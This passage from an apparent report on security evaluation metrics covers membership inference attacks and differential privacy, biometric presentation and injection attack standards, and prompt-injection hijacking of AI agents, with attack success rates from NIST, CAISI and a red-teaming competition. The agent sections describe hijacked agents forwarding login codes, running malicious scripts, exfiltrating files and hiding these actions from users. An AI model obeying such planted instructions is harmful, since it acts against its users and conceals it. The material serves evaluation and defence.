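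They recommend reporting recall at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, false positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the width. ISO's TS 4213 allows this kind of reporting, since it recommends publishing counts at representative operating points, but the tester has to know that the representative point for this attack is at the far left of the curve.

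### The likelihood-ratio test

A low loss on a record is weak evidence that the model trained on it, because some records are easy to predict either way. Carlini and colleagues' Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) corrects for how easy each record is to predict.

The attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the record in question and half without. These are the shadow models. For each one, the attacker notes its confidence *p* in the correct answer and converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and one to the others, then queries the target model and calculates

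Λ = height of the "with" curve at the target's value / height of the "without" curve at the same value

Neyman and Pearson showed that thresholding the exact likelihood ratio gives the highest possible recall at a given false positive rate. LiRA approximates that ratio, because it reduces each model to its confidence on one record and assumes normal distributions.

Here are two invented patients, where every curve has a standard deviation of 1:

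| | Unusual patient | Typical patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average in shadow models trained with the record | 4 | 6 |
| Average in shadow models trained without it | 0 | 5.8 |
| Target model's value | 3.5 | 6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 403 | 1.02 |

Yeom's attack would rate the typical patient as more likely to be a member, because the model's confidence is 99.8% for that patient and only 97.1% for the unusual one. LiRA gives almost no information about whether the typical patient is a member, but identifies the unusual one as a member with near certainty. Real data show a similar pattern. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images to a training set, those images were much easier to detect than ordinary ones.

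Judging attacks by recall changes their order. These are results from Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One loss threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Neural network trained on shadow models' outputs | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Separate loss threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses for outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
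| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Of the older attacks in the table, the one limited to outliers has the lowest accuracy and the highest recall. LiRA's rates amount to correctly identifying 2,100 of 25,000 members and wrongly flagging 25 of 25,000 non-members. Even among variants of LiRA that differed only in how they measured the model's confidence, recall at low false positive rates differed by orders of magnitude, although their AUCs were all between 68% and 72%.

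### Doubts about the new measure

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that researchers have overstated how well LiRA works. Its advantage shrinks considerably when developers use standard methods against overfitting or start from a pre-trained model, and neither reduces the model's accuracy.

Precision also falls when few of the candidates are members. At LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% and false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision is 98.8% if half the candidates are members, 90% if one in ten is, and 46% if one in a hundred is. An insurer that checks every applicant against one hospital's model is probably closer to the last case.

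The same paper found that the records LiRA flagged at extremely low false positive rates varied considerably between runs, while the ranking of records was more stable. A hospital that ran the attack once therefore couldn't assume that patients the attack didn't flag were safe. Very low rates are also hard to measure. A tester who sees no false alarms among 25,000 non-members can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.012%.

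### Language models and faulty benchmarks

For a language model, the record is a piece of text. Several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for attacks on large language models, but according to *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), those studies used flawed test data. They took members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so an attack could score well by recognizing newer text. Anyone can tell, without querying the model, that an article about an event in 2025 wasn't in the training data of a model from 2024.

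*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites work in which "blind" methods, with no access to the model, did far better than published attacks on the same benchmarks. A high score on those benchmarks shows that the two sets of text differ, but it is little evidence of whether the model leaks. In the terms of TS 4213, this would be a channel effect.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using copies of a model saved partway through its training. The text the model has already processed and the text it will process later come from the same source, so an attack can separate them only by what the model has learned. This works for any model whose developers have published the training data and the intermediate copies.

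*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on an open family of language models, after matching members and non-members. The best AUC was 0.68. Attacks did better on larger models up to 13 billion parameters, but no better at 32 billion, and curated mathematical text was far easier to detect than other kinds. Deliberately mismatching the two sets moved AUCs by as much as 0.42, enough to lift an attack from chance (0.5) to 0.92.

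Most attacks on language models leave out the shadow models because training them takes so much compute. To find out whether this explains the weak results, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 small language models and ran LiRA at full strength. On six models with between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters, each trained for one pass on an amount of text suited to its size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and didn't rise steadily with size. Repeating data raised the AUC for a 44-million-parameter model from 0.620 with one pass through the full data to 0.744 with two passes through half of it.

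As in the 0.505 example, these AUCs don't show that the models are safe. Hayes and colleagues chose AUC as their main measure because it is easier to display, though they also plot recall at several fixed false positive rates. They found no correlation between how easily an attacker can detect that a text was in the training data and how easily an attacker can get the model to reproduce it. A developer who tests only for membership inference could therefore miss text that the model will reproduce.

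### Differential privacy as a bound

A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. Differential privacy instead limits every attack in advance, by limiting how much one person's data can affect the result. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft, give the definition. A randomized process is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes S,

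P(outcome in S with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S without it)

Here the process is training, and the outcome is the finished model. Let S be all the models for which an attack would answer that a certain patient was in the data. With the patient's record in the data, the probability of S is the attack's recall for that patient. Without it, the probability is the false positive rate. Therefore

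recall ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 20 | 485 million | No practical limit |

The bound holds for any attack, including those not yet invented, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or computing power. It rules out an attack that identifies 1% of members with no false positives, since e^ε × 0 is 0. But at ε = 20, an attacker could still identify 1% of members with a false positive rate of 2 in 100 billion, which no tester could distinguish from zero.

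Testers can also use the formula to check a developer's claimed ε. LiRA's recall on CIFAR-10 was 84 times its false positive rate, and e^ε equals 84 when ε is about 4.4. If an attack reached that ratio against a model with a claimed ε of 1, and chance could not explain the result, the claim would be false.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by capping each example's influence on a training step and adding random noise. In LiRA's terms, the noise moves the "with" and "without" curves closer together. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tested this defence in a NIST red-team challenge on genomic data. It describes the gap between the curves narrowing as ε falls, until members and non-members look the same.

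More noise makes the model less accurate, but a little may be enough to stop known attacks. Carlini and colleagues found that very small amounts reduced LiRA's performance to chance, although the provable ε was still very large. The bound may be too pessimistic for ordinary data, or a better attack might have succeeded.

### What NIST's guidance adds

Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed the final version of the guidelines, SP 800-226, in March 2025. NIST intends the guidelines to help organizations judge claims such as a vendor's promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. The details below come from the 2023 draft, but the final version keeps its main framework.

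In the draft, Near and Darais report a consensus that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organizations have used values up to 20, but experiments show that values near the top of that range don't always protect people in practice. How to set ε remains an open question, so NIST doesn't prescribe a maximum.

The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as one person's data. If the hospital's guarantee covers a single visit with an ε of 0.5, the limit on recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% is 0.16%. For a patient with ten visits, the ε values add up to 5 and the limit rises to 14.8%. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data as one unit by default. The ε values also add up when an organization releases several analyses of the same data.

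Many guarantees add a second parameter, δ, to the right-hand side of the formula to allow for rare events in which the guarantee fails completely. A program that publishes one randomly chosen patient's full record can satisfy the definition if δ is above 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of patients. Near and Darais therefore want δ to be very small compared with 1/*n*, and prefer variants of differential privacy that don't permit such failures.

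The guarantee doesn't cover everything a patient might consider private. If the model shows that a certain drug often harms the kidneys, an insurer can apply that finding to anyone who takes the drug, including people who were never in the data. The guarantee also doesn't help if someone steals the original records.

According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), NIST's guidance also points to interpreting a privacy guarantee as a trade-off between the attacker's false positive and false negative rates. Under this interpretation, a vendor's ε sets an upper limit on the attack's ROC curve, and a buyer can compare that limit with the results of actual attacks.

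At a high ε, the buyer needs those results. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) advises testing for leaks whenever ε is high, and warns that programming mistakes have weakened privacy even when it was low. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that the relaxed variants, including those with a δ, hardly remove the need for checks after the fact. A hospital that trained its model with an ε of 8 would have no useful limit on an attacker's recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would have to attack its own model to find out how many patients the model exposes.

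## Biometric systems: a standard with separate error rates for attacks

ISO and IEC have a standard that defines separate error rates for attacks, but it covers only biometric systems, which recognize people by their faces, fingerprints, irises or voices. The biometrics subcommittee (SC 37) wrote the standard, not the AI subcommittee (SC 42).

### A photograph of the right person

When a customer logs in to a bank with their face, the system compares a new picture with a stored one and accepts the customer if the two are similar enough. ISO/IEC 19795-1 is the general standard for testing how well such systems perform. The two basic error rates are

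false match rate = accepted comparisons of two different people / all comparisons of two different people

false non-match rate = rejected comparisons of a person with themselves / all comparisons of a person with themselves

The false accept rate and false reject rate are the equivalents for a whole transaction, which may include several attempts or a failed capture.

Suppose a bank's system wrongly accepts 10 of 1,000,000 comparisons between different people and wrongly rejects 100 of 10,000 comparisons of the same person. Its false match rate is 0.001% and its false non-match rate is 1%. A thief who shows his own face has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting into a given customer's account.

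If an attacker holds up a photograph of the customer, the false match rate no longer applies, because the system is comparing two pictures of the same person, which do match. If the photograph is as clear as an ordinary capture and the system doesn't check for photographs, the attacker's chance of success is about 99%, the same as the customer's. Improving the matching software may help the attacker, since software that tolerates poor light and a new haircut will probably tolerate a slightly faded print.

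### An error rate for each type of instrument

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the second edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers attacks such as the thief's photograph. A presentation attack is anything a person presents to the sensor to interfere with the system. The attacker may be an impostor, who wants the system to take him for someone else, or a concealer, who wants to avoid being recognized.

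SC 37 groups attackers' tools, such as photographs, masks and fake fingers, into "species". Tools made by the same method belong to one species, even if they copy different people's features. For example, fake fingerprints cast in the same way from the same material are one species.

Testers calculate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) separately for each species:

APCER = attack presentations of one species that the detector classifies as genuine / all attack presentations of that species

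The corresponding rate for genuine users is the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

BPCER = genuine presentations that the detector classifies as attacks / all genuine presentations

If attacks are the positive cases, APCER is 1 minus the recall for one species, and BPCER is the false positive rate. These formulas are familiar, and the main change is how testers group the attacks.

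An impostor also has to match his victim. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) covers the whole system:

IAPAR = impostor attacks of one species that the system accepts / all impostor attacks of that species

Here is an invented test of three instruments, with 100 presentations each:

| Instrument | Missed by the attack detector | APCER | Accepted by the whole system | IAPAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
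| Printed photograph | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Tablet screen | 2 | 2% | 2 | 2% |
| Silicone mask | 30 | 30% | 18 | 18% |
| All three pooled | 33 of 300 | 11% | 21 of 300 | 7% |

Twelve of the masks got past the detector but didn't look enough like the victim. An attacker who knows these results will use a mask, so the pooled rate of 11% doesn't measure any attacker's chance of success. The tester could also lower the pooled rate to 3.5% by testing 1,000 photographs instead of 100.

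### The worst type, at a given level of effort

SC 37 therefore defines a further rate, the APCER of the most successful species within a given attack potential:

APCER at an attack potential = the highest APCER of any species within that potential

Attack potential measures an attacker's capability, given their knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. The idea comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. If anyone can print a photograph or use a tablet, but making the mask takes an expert and costly materials, the detector's rate is 2% at the lower attack potential and 30% at the higher, so a gym and a border agency could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same test.

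ISO/IEC gives an example of two systems and ten species. The first system detects every attack from nine of the species and none from the tenth, or 90% overall. The second detects 85% of attacks from each species. In a security analysis the first is worse, because an attacker who learns about the tenth species can get in every time. But if the operator can keep that species out, for instance by posting a guard, the first system is better.

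The 2023 edition added the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), which combines security with convenience. It is the sum of IAPAR and the false reject rate at a fixed threshold. A system that rejects everybody has an IAPAR of 0% but a RIAPAR of 100%, so it can't pass as secure. Like other single scores, RIAPAR can hide differences between systems. A system that accepts 18% of masks and rejects 4% of customers has the same RIAPAR, 22%, as one that accepts 2% of masks and rejects 20% of customers.

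The highest of several measured rates also tends to be too high, because chance affects which species looks worst. If ten species all had a true error rate of 5% and each was presented 100 times, the highest measured rate would typically be 8% or 9%. A species with no errors in 100 presentations could still have a true rate of about 3%.

The error rate also depends on what counts as one attack. SC 37 allows an attack presentation to be a single attempt or a transaction with several attempts, and a system's error rate against the same mask will usually be higher when measured per transaction.

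### Why two laboratories may disagree

In ordinary biometric testing, adding more people or using a different group shouldn't change the error rates much. ISO/IEC warns that error rates for attacks aren't stable in this way. The thickness, age, moisture and mixture of a fake fingerprint can all affect the detector, so a tester could define tens of thousands of kinds of fake, called species, from known materials. Testing them all properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations to the sensor, and the results still wouldn't apply to a new material.

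The tester's skill also affects the result. An APCER above 0% proves only that the instrument can work, and someone with more practice might achieve a higher rate. SC 37 considers it valid, at least in a security evaluation, to assume that the attacker always uses the best possible quality and then to rate the effort this requires. Even so, it says that laboratories may not be able to reproduce each other's error rates.

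Measurement standards rarely include such a caveat, and it explains why a vendor's APCER means little unless the report describes the species, the test method and the people who carried out the attacks.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

NIST avoided some of these differences by running every detector on the same images. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of nine types of attack and 21,000 genuine images. The algorithms could use only the picture or video itself, not readings from special sensors or the user's response to a prompt such as a request to blink.

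Results varied widely between algorithms and attack types, and no algorithm was best on every type. With the threshold set so that each algorithm wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images as attacks, the best algorithms for detecting impersonation missed no attacks that used flexible silicone masks, ordinary photographs or screens, but the best one missed 13% of attacks of an undisclosed type, "Type 4". In the separate task of detecting people trying to avoid recognition, the best algorithm missed 62% of Type 4 attacks.

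Results for two algorithms from one developer, ID R&D, show why the type matters. The upper rows come from Ngan and colleagues, and the last two are derived from those rows.

| Impersonation attack | Images | Missed by idrnd-000 | Missed by idrnd-001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 12% | 10% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 3% | 2% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 47% | 42% |
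| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 33% | 42% |
| Photograph or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| Photograph or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| All images pooled | 9,352 | 21% | 25% |
| Worst type | | 47% | 42% |

The first algorithm has the better pooled rate only because nearly half the images were Type 7, the only type on which the second algorithm did worse. The second algorithm's worst rate on any single type is better than the first's. The difference on Type 4 is small enough that chance may explain some of it.

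NIST also reported how many genuine images each algorithm would flag if it missed only 1% of a given attack type. These figures assume a different threshold for each type, but a bank has to choose one threshold without knowing which type an attacker will use. To miss no more than 1% of any type in the table, the bank would need the strictest threshold, the one for Type 4, and either algorithm would then flag 39.5% of genuine images.

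In the ordinary photograph attacks, the edge of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were usually visible. In the zoomed pictures they weren't, and every algorithm made more errors, some considerably more. Some algorithms may have learned to detect hands and frames, which an attacker can keep out of view just by moving the photograph closer to the camera.

NIST initially meant to keep all the attack types secret so that developers wouldn't tune their software to them. It later named the types that several developers could detect well. A buyer can therefore see that Type 4 is a serious weakness, but not what the attack is. Naming it would help buyers guard against it, but would also tell attackers which attack to use.

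Ngan and colleagues used stored images, and nobody tailored an attack to a particular algorithm. The test therefore measured how the detectors handled known attack instruments, and an attacker who adapts to a detector might do better. Combining detectors could help the defender. Summing the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation.

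The test took submissions only in January and February 2023. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025) lists the tests that accept repeat submissions, and presentation attack detection isn't among them. It does list a test on morphs, which are pictures that blend two people's faces so that both might use the same passport. NIST's *FATE MORPH* added results for a new algorithm in January 2026.

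### Video that bypasses the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the picture after the sensor has captured it and before the software analyses it. The attacker might install a virtual camera, a program that appears to the bank's website as a webcam, and feed it a generated video of the customer. The face in the video can turn and blink on request. A detector trained to spot paper edges or silicone will not find either in the video.

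Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts warn injection attacks scale far better than presentation attacks, which are generally manual. Someone who finds a way to inject data can repeat the attack many times.

Europe already has a specification, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). SC 37 and the security subcommittee SC 27 are building on it to write an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* says they are working together because injection involves both biometrics and cybersecurity.

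The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), has error rates for genuine users but none for attacks. Instead, the evaluator gives every successful attack points for the effort it took, first to develop it and then to repeat it in realistic conditions. Here are two invented attacks, with the points from the draft:

| Criterion | Generated video from public photographs | Live face swap during a supervised call |
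| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 3 + 3 | 6 + 4 |
| Expertise | 2 + 2 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 2 + 4 |
| Access to the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | 0 + 0 | 4 + 4 |
| Human supervision | 0 + 0 | 2 + 3 |
| Total | 10 | 44 |

An attack with 10 to 19 points is "basic", and one with 40 or more is "high". A product evaluated at the "substantial" level must withstand every attack with up to 39 points. A successful attack with the generated video would therefore be enough to fail the product. If only the face swap worked, the product would pass, and the evaluator would treat the face swap as a residual risk.

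At this level the laboratory has to try at least ten species of injected material and two methods of injection, and the draft allots 25 person-days to the whole evaluation. The laboratory also has to run at least 300 genuine transactions, and the draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. A buyer can therefore tell from a pass roughly how hard a laboratory tried, which isn't possible from an APCER alone.

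A product fails whether an attack succeeds twice in a thousand attempts or every time. That may be sensible when a program can make the thousand attempts, but a buyer cannot tell from the verdict whether the failure is rare or constant. A laboratory could easily report the success rate for each attack as well.

ISO/IEC lists the project at the working draft stage, and the draft may change a good deal. Biometric Update reports that, as of July 2026, experts were discussing a minimum list of injection methods. ISO/IEC has also approved a project on testing deepfake detectors, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, which aims to make results comparable and repeatable. The committee will have to address the doubts in 30107-3 about whether such results are possible.

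### What other AI systems could borrow

Most of the method would transfer to other classifiers. The maker of a malware detector could report recall separately for files altered by each known technique, give the worst result at each level of attacker effort, and state the false positive rate beside it. This needs no new formula, and it would reveal a technique that always evades detection, which an average over many easily detected attacks could obscure.

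The worst rate still depends on how the tester draws the boundaries between types. Suppose 50 of the 100 masks in the invented test were made of one silicone and 50 of another, and all 30 errors came from the first. Counted as two species, the masks would have error rates of 60% and 0%. SC 37 can at least tie a species to a production method. Malicious text has no such obvious boundary, so evaluators who measure attack success rates for AI agents have to decide which prompts belong together.

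The list of attack types is the harder problem, because the worst rate covers only attacks that somebody thought to test. The injection draft partly addresses this by requiring the laboratory to include attacks that the product's security documents don't list. The quality of the test then depends less on whether the official list is complete and more on whether the testers are as inventive as the attackers.

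## AI agents: attack success rate in NIST's hijacking tests

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks for its user. Agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection in NIST's taxonomy, occurs when an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads during a task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's emails, one of which tells the agent to forward a login code to a stranger. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces hijacking to an old problem in computer security. The agent receives its developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input that doesn't clearly mark which parts it should obey.

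### Why a confusion matrix fits badly

The malware detector gave one of two answers for each file, and the tester knew which was correct. An agent takes actions, such as reading, clicking and sending messages. During an attack, it may do what the user wanted, what the attacker wanted, both or neither, so testers have to judge its actions.

The set of inputs isn't fixed either, because the attacker can write any text, put it in any email or web page the agent might open, and rewrite it after each failure. Precision and recall still suit a filter that screens incoming text for hidden instructions, because it sorts its inputs into classes. But they don't measure what the agent will do with the text that gets through.

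The harms also differ in severity, but a confusion matrix would count one error whether an agent sends a stranger a harmless email or deletes the user's files.

Testers report the attack success rate, which here is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. An agent that refuses to open any email gets 0%, the best possible score, so testers also need to report how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, much as biometric testers report rejected customers alongside missed attacks.

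### From 11% to 81%

NIST's US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its hijacking tests in January 2025.

The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: office work, travel booking, Slack messages and banking. Each scenario combines a legitimate user task with an "injection task" that the attacker wants the agent to do. In the Slack setting of UK AISI's *AgentDojo*, one user task is to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice, and one injection task is to send Alice a link. The travel setting has 20 user tasks and 7 injection tasks, which makes 140 possible pairs.

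CAISI fixed several bugs in the scenarios and added more serious injection tasks, including running a program from an untrusted address, stealing files in bulk and sending personalized phishing emails. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks.

The strongest of those existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The testers and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought the agent fairly safe.

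The testers developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured the 81% success rate on the rest, which they had held back. TS 4213 requires the same separation for a classifier, but here it kept the testers from tuning their attacks to the test. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might succeed without knowing much about the system.

Adaptive attacks exposed a similar gap in defended image classifiers, and defences for agents have the same weakness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), citing 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, reports that adaptive attacks easily bypass published defences with a claimed attack success rate of 0%.

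### An average over unequal harms

CAISI also measured the success rates of five injection tasks separately. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting them and demanding a ransom. Success rates averaged 57% but varied widely by task. The attack that made the agent download and run a malicious script succeeded often, and it is one of the most damaging because the attacker can then launch other attacks from the user's computer. The ransom attack succeeded much less often, though a single success would be very harmful.

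An invented example shows how the average can mislead. An update changes an agent's results on two attacks:

| Attack | Cost of one success | Success rate before | Success rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless email | $0 | 90% | 50% |
| Ransom | $50,000 | 10% | 20% |
| Average success rate | | 50% | 35% |
| Expected cost of one ransom attempt | | $5,000 | $10,000 |

The average attack success rate falls by 15 points, but the expected cost of the attack that matters doubles. In practice, the costs would be rough guesses, but a tester can report the success rate for each task without estimating them.

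### Success after many attempts

An agent may respond differently each time it meets the same text, so an attacker who fails once can try again. The calculation is the same as for the malware author's fifty files. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has a chance of about 87% of working at least once in 100 attempts.

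This assumes that every task is equally vulnerable. If half the tasks are immune and the attack works 4% of the time on the others, the average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has succeeded on 98% of the vulnerable tasks, or about 49% of all tasks. In the extreme case, where the attack always works on 2% of tasks and never on the others, further attempts gain nothing.

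| Pattern behind a 2% average | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task at 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Half immune, half at 4% | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 2% always succeed, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average success rate, any variation between tasks lowers the figure. Ten attempts hardly distinguish the first two patterns, so a tester who wants to know how well an agent resists a persistent attacker has to run many more.

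The 49% figure applies to an attacker who needs one particular task to go wrong. An attacker who tries 100 different users once each, and can succeed with any of them, has an 87% chance of at least one success under either of the first two patterns, because each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success.

When CAISI ran each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If every attempt had the same 57% chance of working, the second figure would have been almost exactly 100%. Both figures would fit, for example, if the attacks never worked in about a fifth of the cases and worked 71% of the time in the rest.

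A real attacker's attempts aren't independent either. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts, while a system that blocks the sender after three suspicious emails limits k to three.

### Figures from developers

Anthropic publishes attack success rates by number of attempts for several of its models. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate, as if every scenario were equally vulnerable.

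| Model and test | 1 attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

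The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The last two rows come from Anthropic's report, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). In every row the measured rate is below the formula's estimate, most clearly after 100 or more attempts, so the formula is a poor substitute for running the attempts. The gap suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

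The rows don't all come from the same test, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure progress. The last two rows share a benchmark, which uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). On that benchmark, the best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% after 15 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 20.0%.

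Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The attack success rate through its graphical interface was 78.6%, which safeguards around the model reduced to 57.1%.

Opus 5 did better in a web browser, where attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with them. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is bold for a result of this size. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will meet, zero successes would be consistent with up to 2.3% of all such scenarios being vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

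Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. In agent tests without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An agent can therefore resist hidden instructions well and still help a malicious user.

### DeepSeek, twelve times as likely

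In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

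NIST's announcement gives the ratio of the two attack success rates but not the rates themselves. Twelve times could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, and a buyer might accept 1% but not 5%. The ratio also shrinks as the attacker keeps trying. If attempts are independent and all tasks are equally vulnerable, rates of 12% and 1% per attempt rise to 99.8% and 39% after 50 attempts, a ratio of about 2.5. So DeepSeek's agents may be far more vulnerable than the comparison agents to a single poisoned email, while both are unsafe against a persistent attacker.

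The evaluation also had a political purpose. The White House had directed the centre to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary presented the result as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a good reason to publish the rates and the attacks so that others can repeat the test, though it doesn't make the measurement wrong.

### A public competition

CAISI's main published work on agent security in 2026 draws on a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the centre contributed to the method of analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests.

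The competition's 464 participants attacked 13 models. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, kept the agent's final message from revealing it. Participants saw the preceding conversation and knew which action they had to cause. No model resisted every attack. Dziemian and colleagues report success rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found no statistically significant link between a model's robustness and its score on a test of scientific knowledge.

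The 0.5% is one of three rates that the competition produced for Opus 4.5:

| What the testers counted | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Successful attempts, out of about 12,000 | 0.5% |
| Successes when they re-ran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one of the models | 2.5% |
| Scenarios in which anyone found a successful attack | 35.1% (13 of 37) |

The third rate may matter most to a company whose agent does one job all day, since a determined group found a successful attack for about a third of the jobs. The second rate depends on which model the attacks had already worked on. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A tester could therefore raise or lower a model's rate considerably by choosing which attacks to re-run.

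Requiring the attack to stay hidden lowered the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the conditions in about 53% of those, for a success rate of 8.5%. The 16% probably matters more to a company that has lost its files, because it counts harmful actions whether or not they were hidden.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the agent's task. That seems too strong. The rates average over all participants, and a few skilled ones disproportionately influenced the results, so an expert's own success rate could be well above the average.

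### When two rates can be compared

Researchers at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound. For a comparison to be sound, they say, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must validly measure its quantity. Their examples are jailbreaks, attacks that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse, but the argument applies equally to hijacking.

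The simplest mistake in comparing attack success rates is to ignore the number of attempts. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its new jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The testers had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but had generated only one response with the rival. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the new method might have won even if it were no better. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated unaltered requests 50 times on a model that another study had found to be among the safest, and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in that earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

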